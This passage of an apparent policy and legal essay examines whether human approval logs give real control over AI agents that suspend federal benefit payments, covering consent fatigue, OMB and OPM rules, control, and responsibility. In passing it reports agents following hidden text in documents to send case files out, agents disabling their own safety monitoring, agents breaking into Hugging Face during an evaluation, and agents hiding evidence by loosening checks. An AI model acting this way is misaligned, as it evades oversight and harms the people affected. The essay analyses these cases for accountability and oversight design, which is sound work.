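| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more requests | 97% | 95% | 1.02 | 7.4% |

The hypothetical careless reviewer is quite realistic, even though none of these people were reviewing benefit payments and a dangerous command is a different kind of error from an outdated wage. If A's approvals were like the testers' late in a session, they would give almost no evidence that any suspension was sound.

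Approval requests can also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't explain what the action would do; some reports had both problems. For example, a user might approve a short command without seeing the code in the script it runs. A's screen of totals also didn't explain what the action would do.

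### Consent fatigue and non-repudiation

NIST calls the loss of attention through repeated requests consent fatigue, and compares it to a known attack in which someone who has stolen a password keeps sending the owner login notifications until the owner approves one to make them stop. Agents that ask for approval too often can train people into the same habit without any attacker, but an attacker could also exploit it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

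NIST extends its warning about reflexive approval to non-repudiation, which matters in a dispute because it ties a person to a particular action. A can't credibly deny having clicked, especially if A signed with a PIV card. But A can admit the click and still credibly say, "I had no idea that payment 217 was in there." The batch size, the 40 seconds and the screen of totals all support A's account, and a stronger signature would not weaken it.

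An agency can't solve this by making A tick a box that says "I have reviewed every case," because A may tick that box by reflex too. The log would then contain a false statement by A, which would create a new problem for A.

### When OMB requires human oversight

The main federal rules on AI oversight are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), an OMB memorandum known as M-25-21. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and the benefits agent falls under one of them, decisions on whether someone remains eligible for a benefit.

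For high-impact AI, an agency must:

- test the system before using it
- complete an impact assessment, with an independent review and the signature of the person who accepts the risk
- monitor performance and possible harm
- train and assess the people who operate the system
- provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability
- offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
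- collect feedback from users and the public, where appropriate

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, and these practices do not apply to the intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden administration version. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) notes that the earlier version also required agencies to notify people affected by certain systems and let them opt out.

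The oversight requirement is two sentences and a footnote. It doesn't require approval before each action, limit caseloads or make agencies measure how many errors their reviewers catch. According to the footnote, human approval would be impractical for some uses, such as a safety mechanism that has to react immediately. The training requirement is more useful because it covers whether operators can interpret the AI's output and act on it, but training would not give A the other 19 hours and 59 minutes of review time.

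An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a specific system if the officer determines in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, but agencies must still follow the practices where practicable.

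Some agencies expect to use waivers sparingly. The Department of Labor says in its compliance plan that it expects to issue none, according to Langevin. At the Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, the chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, even the prohibitions on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Such a waiver would not by itself release the department from M-25-21.

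### How an approval can change the classification

An agency doesn't need a waiver if it decides that the system isn't high-impact. That classification depends on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result (Kupor, 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*).

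Under this reading, AI that screens résumés and recommends whom to reject can fall outside the high-impact category, even though hiring is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The agency must document the facts that justify the exception. OPM was responding to what it saw as excessive caution. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, and an employee who tries AI risks accusations of misuse while others in the agency get the benefit.

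The memo is stricter about approvals than its conclusions suggest. Kupor writes that AI output can be a principal basis for a decision "even where a human formally approves the result", and that agencies must examine what actually justifies the decision. If officials approve the output without examining the underlying record, or write reasons that merely restate the AI's, the agency must treat the system as high-impact. For résumé screening, the official must have access to the source documents, and the agency must check samples for accuracy, especially where the AI would remove an applicant from consideration.

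The memo covers only hiring, but the same test would clearly classify the agent in the benefits case as high-impact. A saw only totals, so the agent's list was the basis for the suspensions. The log entry that names A as the approver is the best evidence that the agent is high-impact.

However, agencies classify a system before they have such evidence. If the benefits agency declares in good faith that an official will independently review every suspension, it can classify the agent as not high-impact. OMB's requirements to monitor the system and train its operators then no longer apply, though those measures are the most likely to reveal that the official has stopped reviewing. Kupor's memo partly guards against this in hiring, because its model form requires agencies to revisit the classification if tests or audits show that the review isn't working, but this safeguard depends on someone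 running those checks.

In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but raised a similar concern that summaries and recommendations about a candidate can strongly affect the outcome without triggering any safeguards. Several agencies had already reasoned in their AI inventories that a tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't make the decision itself. Agencies can therefore benefit from a policy meant to reward genuine review just by claiming to do it.

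### Ben Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some let officials override the software, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green first argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. They defer to wrong predictions, override correct ones, and struggle to judge how accurate a prediction is. Explanations or training don't reliably fix this. Green then argues that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes faulty algorithms seem safe, which helps agencies adopt them. It also lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to frontline staff, who may have had little power over the result.

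Green concludes that agencies, not their critics, should have the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and that experiments support the proposed oversight. The public should then be able to review its justification, and the agency should need democratic approval to proceed.

The evidence on agents mostly supports the first argument where people approve long series of short requests. The Dutch experiments show that it is less convincing for slower decisions by people who have the facts in front of them. Even Yan's participants stopped about 60 per cent of the unnecessary actions, and an agency that abolished approval would lose that protection. Recipients may also value being able to tell a person that their hours were cut in October, however often that person makes mistakes.

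Green's proposal only asks agencies to measure what oversight achieves, however, so it doesn't depend on oversight being worthless. M-25-21 requires agencies to test the AI before using it, but doesn't explicitly require them to test it together with its reviewers. A benefits agency could easily find that its agent is wrong 7.5 per cent of the time, assume that A will catch the errors, and never check whether A does.

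### The staffing dispute

Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture and Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection, who disagreed about humans in the loop in October 2026, were both partly right. Rojas's point about staff shortages is hard to dispute. An agency with ten agents like the benefits agent, each producing 400 suspensions a day, would need 25 full-time reviewers. Without them, a rule requiring human approval will mostly produce approvals like A's.

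According to Will, Rojas would let an agent work without a person only if the agency had a sound risk management framework, had analysed its networks and had a well-protected buffer zone between them and the outside. These are good conditions for preventing break-ins, but they wouldn't help the 30 recipients, whose problem was an outdated wage file.

Phogat was concerned that AI threatens security measures that agencies had considered extremely secure. If an agent that has been tampered with can pass for a working one, a person who checks its output against another source may be the last safeguard, but agencies would still need to find people to do the checking.

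An agency that can't review every case can have the agent do less, so that its staff can keep up, instead of relying on nominal approval. It can also remove the approval step and record that the agent acted alone under rules that a named manager set. This second option protects recipients less than real review does, but hardly less than a reviewer who approves 95 per cent of the errors. It also makes the record more accurate, because nobody would later mistake an automatic approval for a considered one.

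### Designs that might make approval mean more

Risk tiers are the most common proposal. Surapani and colleagues would let an agent read low-risk data under narrow permissions with logging, have a server check medium-risk operations, and ask a person again only for serious actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. They concede that nobody yet knows how often to ask. Too many requests lead people to approve mechanically, but with too few, the request may come after the damage is done.

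Tiers work well for an agent that makes 1,000 harmless queries for every serious action. They help the benefits agency less, because each of the 400 payment suspensions is serious. The agency could also sort the suspensions by uncertainty, an approach Microsoft has proposed, according to the *Singapore Consensus*. A might then review only recipients whose wages are close to the limit or whose employers often file late. This filter would catch the recipient whose hours were cut in October only if somebody had thought of that risk in advance.

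People review plans more attentively than individual requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, against 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some rejections surely reflect taste or quality rather than danger, so the gap doesn't show that plan reviewers catch more serious errors. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue. In the benefits case, a plan review might have added a three-day wait for corrected wages, which would have protected the recipient behind payment 217, but it could not have caught an error in one person's file.

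People can also set standing rules in advance, but in an early study these clearly didn't provide the expected protection. Yan had 35 participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8 per cent of the actions that went beyond its tasks, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group without rules. Perhaps having set rules made them feel safer. Yan recruited some of the group with rules separately, so the comparison was not fully randomised. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control.

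The choice of screen may matter more than the number of requests. Kahn and colleagues review research suggesting that the best designs make people verify the output independently. The agency could show A the wage record and the limit, have A decide, and reveal the agent's conclusion only afterwards. This would take most of the three minutes per case, so it suits a small number of cases.

The agency could test whether reviewers are paying attention by mixing known wrong suspensions, perhaps copies of past mistakes, into A's work. The software would remove them before they reached the payment system. Twenty would be enough to tell the two hypothetical reviewers apart. If A approved 19, A's true approval rate for such errors would very probably be above 75 per cent. If A approved four, it would very probably be below 44 per cent. The agency could then use A's approval rate as the denominator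 of the likelihood ratio.

Airports have long used this method, with software that inserts fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays. Some laboratory evidence suggests it could also improve attention. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that people miss far more targets in visual searches when targets are rare. Short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback kept their performance up when targets became rare again. Finding a weapon in an X-ray is quite different from finding an outdated wage in a file, and there seems to be no published test of seeded errors with people who supervise AI agents. The agency would also have to decide whether a reviewer who fails gets a lighter workload or a reprimand. Reviewers who fear a reprimand may start rejecting sound cases to be safe.

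Sampled review takes the least time. If A draws 40 of the 400 cases at random and checks each for three minutes, the work takes two hours instead of 20. If the batch contains 30 errors, the sample has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. On average it will include three, and A can send the batch back if A recognises them. If the batch contains only two errors, the chance of drawing at least one falls to 19 per cent.

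Checking a sample is therefore a good way to detect widespread errors by an agent, but it gives an individual recipient little protection. For this reason, the log should record which cases A opened. If payment 217 was not among the 40, its entry should show that A approved the batch after checking a sample and did not review this payment.

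## Recorded authorisation and actual control

Official A could have thought hard about the batch and still had little power over payment 217. The argument's fifth premise is that the person named in the log had control over what the agent did. A log records authorisation, meaning that someone permitted an action or a class of actions. Control is a person's real ability to understand, foresee, change or stop what an agent does. It depends on things that logs rarely record, such as screen design or caseload size.

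Suppose that Executive B, a senior manager at the benefits agency, set A's caseload by deciding that one official would approve a batch of 400 suspensions every working day. B's name does not appear in entry 48,213.

### What control consists of

Control has four components. Knowledge means having the facts that bear on the particular action, such as whether the wage figure is current. Foresight means knowing what the agent is likely to do and how it tends to go wrong. The ability to intervene is the power to stop, change or undo an action. The fourth component is enough time to use the other three before the harm happens.

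| Component | Official A | Executive B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Saw the batch totals, but no wage records | Knew nothing about payment 217, but could ask for the agent's error rate |
| Foresight | Had seen months of batches that looked accurate | Could expect about 30 wrong suspensions per batch, if anyone had tested the agent |
| Ability to intervene | Could approve or reject the batch | Could shrink the batch, change the screen, add reviewers or switch the agent off |
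| Time | One working day for 20 hours of checking | Months |

A's share of control can be roughly estimated. At three minutes per case, A can check 160 of the 400 cases in an eight-hour day without breaks. On average, those 160 include 12 of the 30 errors. If A stops four errors in five, like the careful reviewer in the earlier example, A will catch about ten. The other 20 will go through no matter how hard A works.

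This assumes that A can remove single cases from the batch instead of having to accept or reject all 400.

### Four combinations

Authorisation and control can occur separately, as these federal examples show. Only the Army's is real.

| | Someone has control | Nobody has control |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | Army Cyber Command trains agents in a sandbox, where operators check their work and can retrain them | A approves 400 suspensions from a screen of totals |
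| **Unauthorised** | A caseworker runs an unapproved agent on a list of addresses, reads each change and can undo it | The benefits agent follows hidden text in an employer's document and sends case files to an outside address |

An auditor who checked only for authorisation would fault the caseworker and pass A's approval. The caseworker did break the rules and should answer for that. But if one of the addresses turns out to be wrong, the caseworker can explain how it happened, and A cannot do the same for payment 217.

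The hidden-text case may even look authorised in the log, if A's permission covered sending email.

### How permission outruns control

Granting broad access is the simplest way to authorise more than one can control. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives a hypothetical example from scientific computing, DeBardeleben's field at Los Alamos National Laboratory. An agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation can read the solver's output, change the settings and resubmit the job. It could make the job finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that revealed the problem. Its permissions allow both changes, and either would complete the task, but would also hide evidence that the scientists need.

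When other people become involved, an assistant designed around a single user may also treat their words as the user's own input or extend the user's permissions to them, according to *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies of such assistants. If A's agent reads the transcript of a team meeting, it could take a colleague's remark about clearing the backlog as an instruction from A.

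An agent's use can drift from its original purpose. Suppose B approved the benefits agent in spring to draft lists for caseworkers, and in autumn a developer connected those lists to the payment system. The spring approval would still be on file, and an investigator might assume it covered the suspensions.

Drift can also happen within a single task. OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and reports that training them to retain instructions helped. The company also built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run and can pause it and alert the user. If a monitor like that detected the problem, it could give A more time and a better chance to intervene. It probably wouldn't detect an outdated wage file, because an agent that reads one is following its instructions.

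If an attacker plants instructions in a document that A has never opened, A has almost no way to foresee their effect. The attacker will also try to make the resulting action look routine.

Sometimes an agent interprets its instructions too broadly even though nobody has planted anything. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A log could accurately record both the instruction and the action, but an investigator would still have to decide whether the instruction authorised the action. If the monitoring was the user's only means of stopping the agent, the user would also lose control of the agent without choosing to.

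A detailed reconstruction can't make up for a lack of human control at the time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days. As DeBardeleben points out, no human directed each step, but people at OpenAI had set the goal, reduced the model's refusals and relied on containment that failed. An investigator would find more human control in those earlier decisions than in the 17,600 actions.

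### Teams of agents

Foresight is even harder when several agents share a job, like the coordinator, case agent and payment agent in the earlier example. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that behave safely alone also do so in a team.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. They worked from the records of 400 patients, and the researchers tested the program on another 100. The program was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The test group included 28 patients with sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if everyone else went home at a cost of $500, the average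 would be $1,445.

The study compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. It ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

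A second task, recommending news articles, involved a trade-off between getting page views and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17 points. An agency therefore couldn't predict a team's behaviour from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on other work.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave helping to someone else. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they discovered harm less often. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. The single agent's average advantage across the five models fell from 24 points to 4 once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and attempted a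 fix.

That is good evidence for the explanation on this task, but it is a statistical association. The AI model that labelled the behaviour was given the outcome of each run beforehand, though it had to quote evidence for each label. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The study covers only one company's models.

Having agents review one another's work didn't consistently close the gap, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent with authority to change any part of the work.

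These agents aren't morally responsible, but the result is a warning to anyone who delegates to them. A delegation token can list every agent in the chain without showing that none of them checked the whole job.

### The responsibility gap

If A had little control, perhaps nobody had enough. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this is true of some machines:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had sufficient control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely among alternatives.
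2. A machine that learns while in use acts on rules that its manufacturer and operator did not write and may be unable to inspect.
3. For some of its actions, neither of them could have predicted or prevented what it did.
4. Nobody else had more control than they did.
5. It is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

In one example, a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since the sale.

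Matthias calls having a human expert verify the machine's output the "trivial solution". If an expert were available for every machine, nobody would need the machine. Rudolf Rojas made a similar complaint about staffing at the Department of Agriculture. But an agency can check some cases without checking them all, and one that can't check 400 a day may be able to check 160.

The argument doesn't fit the benefits agent very well. Many current agents run on models that don't learn during use, although their behaviour still varies with what they read. More importantly, learning didn't cause the error in payment 217. The agent compared an outdated wage with a limit, and a conventional program would have made the same mistake. Employers often correct wages late, so B could have foreseen this kind of error.

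B could not have foreseen that payment 217 in particular would be wrong. This matters to Matthias, who argues that statistics about a machine's performance don't help to settle responsibility because they don't guarantee against errors. This is the weakest step in the argument, because if B knew that about 30 people per batch would wrongly lose their income, B chose that risk for them. Similarly, a driver who speeds past a school every morning is clearly to blame for hitting a child, even though the driver couldn't predict which child would step into the road.

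Matthias's conclusion is more convincing for A, who had no realistic way to find about 20 of the 30 errors. A model update could also create a true responsibility gap if it caused a new kind of mistake that no reasonable test would have revealed. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society usually shares the cost and blames nobody. The recipients might accept that if the agency promptly restored their money.

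### Many hands

In a government agency, the trouble is often that many people each have a little control. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. It can be set out as an argument too:

1. Many people contribute to what an agency does.
2. Most contributions are small, and the outcome would often have been the same without any one of them.
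3. Each contributor can therefore point to the others.
4. If all these excuses are valid, nobody is responsible.

Thompson rejects that conclusion and two common ways around it, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson's alternative is to judge each person by whether their act or omission was a cause of the outcome and whether they acted without ignorance or compulsion.

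In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) applies these criteria to the usual excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" can't be valid, because it would excuse every person in turn. Ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. To be responsible for a subordinate's mistake, an executive need only have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were probable. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean they disliked their options, so one has to ask what those options were.

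By these standards, B is responsible for the pattern of errors, because any competent manager would expect it after assigning 20 hours of checking to an eight-hour day. A has a better excuse, but not a complete one, because A could have checked some of the cases and told B in writing that one person couldn't check 400. If A approved batches for months without objecting, A shares some of the blame for the arrangement, though less if objecting would have put A's job at risk.

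Computers increase the number of hands involved in a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that responsibility is harder to assign as systems become more complex. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed the problem of many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were that people accept bugs as inevitable, blame the computer, and let software companies own their products without being liable for them. In the benefits case, the hands include the employer who filed late, the developer who built the screen and the vendor that supplied the model.

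Even a fair division of blame may leave some harm that no individual's fault is large enough to explain. Thompson therefore proposes making specific people responsible for the design of the organisation. They would look for flaws in its structure and either fix them or recommend changes. If they failed, it would be clear whom to blame for the next disaster. These overseers must be independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult because the people who know the benefits agent best probably work for the team that built it. An agent's sponsor could fill this role only if the job included the power to change the batch size.

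Investigators can compile a thorough record without making such judgements. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people, reviewed thousands of documents and published a 567-page report, but deliberately avoided assigning individual blame. Thompson quotes one of its co-chairs as saying that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson understands the political calculation, but argues that avoiding individual blame made the report a poorer guide for later officials.

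### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what a system must be like for people to remain in control of it. They developed their account for autonomous weapons but mean it to apply more widely. They argue that being in the loop isn't enough, because a person may lack the information or options to influence what happens. They propose two necessary conditions for control, tracking and tracing.

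Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them. One can test this by asking whether the agent would leave a payment alone if the recipient were still entitled to it. It didn't do so for payment 217, because it responded to the number in the file instead of the person's current wage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a similar example of a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had actually learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures.

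No system tracks perfectly, so someone has to set a threshold. The benefits agent is right in 92.5 per cent of its suspensions. Whether that is enough depends on how bad it is to stop a person's income by mistake, which is a moral question that can't be settled by examining logs.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand, or be able to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it.

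People can fail these tests even if each of them knows something relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to take responsibility for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen at the benefits agency. Its developer may know that wage files are often out of date but assume that A checks for corrections. A may know that they must answer for the suspensions but assume that the agent already allows for late corrections. Then neither would meet both tests, even though the log correctly names A.

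B is the best candidate to meet both conditions. B can ask the developer how the agent works and, as a senior manager, should expect blame if it goes wrong. But B might count as being "in the position to understand" without ever having asked, so an agency that wanted real control would have to make sure that B had.

Under this account, A also has a duty before the first approval. Pilots should check whether their equipment will let them do what they ought to do, and if they don't, they may be responsible for an emergency they can no longer prevent. Similarly, A should have noticed on the first day that a screen of totals made review impossible. Designers, in turn, have a duty not to make that check unduly difficult. If A's training materials said that the agent had already verified every wage, much of A's responsibility would pass to whoever wrote or approved them.

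Control in this sense doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If B knew about the 30 errors and kept the agent running because it saved money, the agent would be tracking B's reasons very well, so B's control would be clearer even though B's conduct would be worse.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes what tends to happen to people in A's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system may likewise absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers. Her reasoning is roughly that automation spreads control among machines, designers and operators, but people still hold the operator responsible, even though the operator had only limited control.

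One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve was stuck open, but a light in the control room led operators to believe that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes.

Elish's case studies show that blame can be misdirected in this way, but not how often it happens. Operators are sometimes at fault, and the term shouldn't be used to excuse them automatically. If A had skipped the review to go to lunch, A would deserve blame for the ten or so errors that a diligent official would have caught.

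Still, an audit trail could make the problem worse. An investigator who searches for payment 217 will find A's name in seconds, but might need weeks of interviewing people and reading old emails to establish that B set the caseload. The sub-postmasters in the Horizon case were also easy to find, because their user names were on the transactions.

### Whether choosing the risk closes the gap

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility includes several practices, so people may still be able to demand an explanation or insist on changes when nobody deserves blame.

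Another reply is that whoever deploys a machine chooses its risks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a military version by the legal scholar Mark Roorda. He argues that commanders who follow proper targeting procedures will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons can behave as intended, and that those who use them elsewhere are clearly responsible.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can be in control without being present at the moment of action. But they doubt that procedures alone are enough, since a commander would have to judge, among other things, how accurate the weapon is, whether civilians may be nearby, whether an enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could switch the weapon off in time. A commander may be required to make these judgements without being able to.

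The objection is less serious for B, who had months to ask ordinary management questions: how often the agent is wrong, how late employers' corrections arrive, and how many cases A can check in a day. If B didn't ask, Thompson's standard of negligent ignorance applies. The reply therefore works quite well for the benefits agency, at least when the errors are predictable. It doesn't make A responsible, because A didn't decide to deploy the agent.

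### Responsibility accepted in advance

An agreement could perhaps close a remaining gap in responsibility. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility. A person of sufficiently high standing would accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does, even without any other causal link to its actions. In exchange, the person would have the prestige of the office.

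An official who accepts responsibility for an AI agent is like someone who guarantees a friend's loan. If the friend defaults, the guarantor must pay the bank even if they did nothing wrong, but they are not guilty of the default. Similarly, the official can take on a duty to explain and repair the agent's mistakes, but a signature can't make them blameworthy for errors they had no way to prevent.

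For the bargain to be fair, the person should be able to refuse, know the likely consequences and get something worthwhile in return. B's post comes with a senior salary, and B can reduce the risk by changing how the agent operates. A may have been given the responsibility through a new line in a job description. At 30 errors a day and 250 working days a year, A would be accepting responsibility for about 7,500 wrongly stopped payments a year, and probably doesn't know it. Champagne and Tonkens also require the person to have high standing, which would rule A out.

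Incentives are another reason to hold B accountable. Suppose the agency reprimands whoever signed for a batch if it contains any wrong suspension. Even if A were diligent, about 20 errors would get through and A would be reprimanded, so A would have no reason to work harder. If A were instead penalised for each error, diligence would cut the total by only a third, and A might do better by rejecting sound suspensions or finding another job. If B were penalised for each error and hired enough careful reviewers, errors would fall from 30 to about six. But B has less reason to pay for those reviewers if the agency has already agreed to blame A.

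Since penalties can't influence the agent directly, DeBardeleben argues that accountability must lead to controls that are in place before the agent acts, or it will come mainly after the damage is done. B can order these controls, while A can only request them.

Advance acceptance also has a political risk. Thompson wrote in 1980 that officials who declare "I accept full responsibility" often strengthen their own position, and that the ritual can block inquiry into what everyone involved actually did. A statement signed before anything has gone wrong could have the same effect. To reduce that risk, B's acceptance should specify the batch size, the number of reviewers and the error rate that B knew about. If the agency links it to every batch in the audit trail, an investigator who looks up payment 217 will find B's decision next to A's approval.

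## Who made the decision in federal administrative law

The 400 suspensions must legally count as somebody's decision before anyone can face legal consequences for their part in them. The log lists Official A as the approver, Executive B set the caseload, and wage-agent-07 picked the recipients. The statute governing the benefit probably mentions none of them. Such statutes typically give the power to the head of the agency, who in this case did not know about payment 217.

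Courts ask whether the person who acted had the authority to do so, and sometimes whether that person actually made the decision. They enforce limits on authority fairly strictly. They also expect the decision-maker to have considered the matter, but they rarely let anyone investigate whether that happened.

### Who may hold the power

An agency head can't decide everything, so most federal decisions depend on subdelegation, in which officials pass on power that Congress gave them. The D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004) is a leading case on the limits of subdelegation. Congress had told the Commission to determine which network components the established local phone companies had to share with competitors. The Commission handed much of that job to state regulators.

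The court struck this down. When Congress gives a power to a federal officer or agency, courts presume that a subordinate may exercise it unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise. Courts do not presume this for outsiders, including private companies and state governments. The court's main reason was that the agency clearly remains accountable when a subordinate decides, but it may be less clear who is accountable when an outsider does. In *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, Stephenson (2023), a law professor who was a clerk at the time, credits the opinion with bringing order to a confused area of law.

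An agency may still have outsiders gather facts or give advice, and it may make a permit conditional on a related local approval. But it must make the final decision itself and may not "rubber-stamp" an outsider's decision. A vague claim that the agency had the final say is not enough.

A is a subordinate, so A's power to suspend payments is probably valid. The agent is harder to classify, because courts developed these categories for people and institutions. When the agent compares wages with a limit, it seems to be gathering facts, but when it chooses whose payment to stop, it seems to be making a decision, unless A really makes that choice.

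The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets a further limit. Anyone who holds a continuing federal office and exercises significant authority is an "officer", and only the President, a court or the head of a department may appoint officers. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this rule to the judges who hear cases inside the Securities and Exchange Commission. Commission staff had chosen the judge who heard the case against Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser. The Court ordered a new hearing before a different, properly appointed official, even though the commissioners had reviewed the result themselves.

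Nobody can appoint an AI agent to an office. If an agency let one exercise significant authority alone, a challenger could argue that no officer had made the decision. That constitutional argument is untested, and it would be weak for routine benefit decisions, which ordinary employees already make. An agency might also overcome it simply by giving an officer the power to reverse any of the agent's suspensions, even if the officer never used it. The Supreme Court adopted a similar remedy in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021). It found that patent judges had too much unsupervised power, and solved the problem by letting the head of the patent office review their decisions, without requiring review of any particular one.

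### Whether the official has to consider the case

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court considered an order, signed by Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace, that set maximum fees at the Kansas City stockyards. The affected firms alleged that Wallace had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on conversations with staff. The Court held that this would be unlawful if true, because "the one who decides must hear."

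The Court meant "hear" loosely. Someone else may take the testimony, and subordinates may sift and analyse it, but the person who decides must consider the evidence that justifies the result. When the case went back for trial, Wallace testified that he had read parts of the roughly 10,000-page transcript and the firms' briefs. In 1938 the Court accepted this as enough consideration, but it threw out the order because the firms hadn't had a fair chance to answer the government's case.

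The dispute returned to the Court in 1941, after the firms had questioned Wallace at length about how he had reached a later decision. This time the Court held that he should never have been questioned. Courts don't cross-examine judges about how they reached a judgment, and the Court thought senior officials deserved the same respect.

Together, the *Morgan* decisions require an official to consider the evidence but usually prevent anyone from asking whether the official did. This restriction is sensible because if every losing party could question the official who signed, senior officials would spend much of their time testifying, and staff might stop giving them frank advice. But it also makes careless officials hard to distinguish from careful ones.

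### The presumption of regularity

Courts rely on the presumption of regularity, which Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, describes as the assumption that the government follows the rules and tells the truth, including about how and why it reached a decision. Gavoor and Platt, in *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity*, observe that courts apply the presumption in varying ways and that the Supreme Court has never described its contours.

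The presumption can extend to what an official knew. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), the government tried to undo a sale of German patents seized during the First World War. It argued that Frank Polk, the official who had authorised the sale, had not known the important facts. The Court presumed that he had known them, since there was no clear evidence to the contrary.

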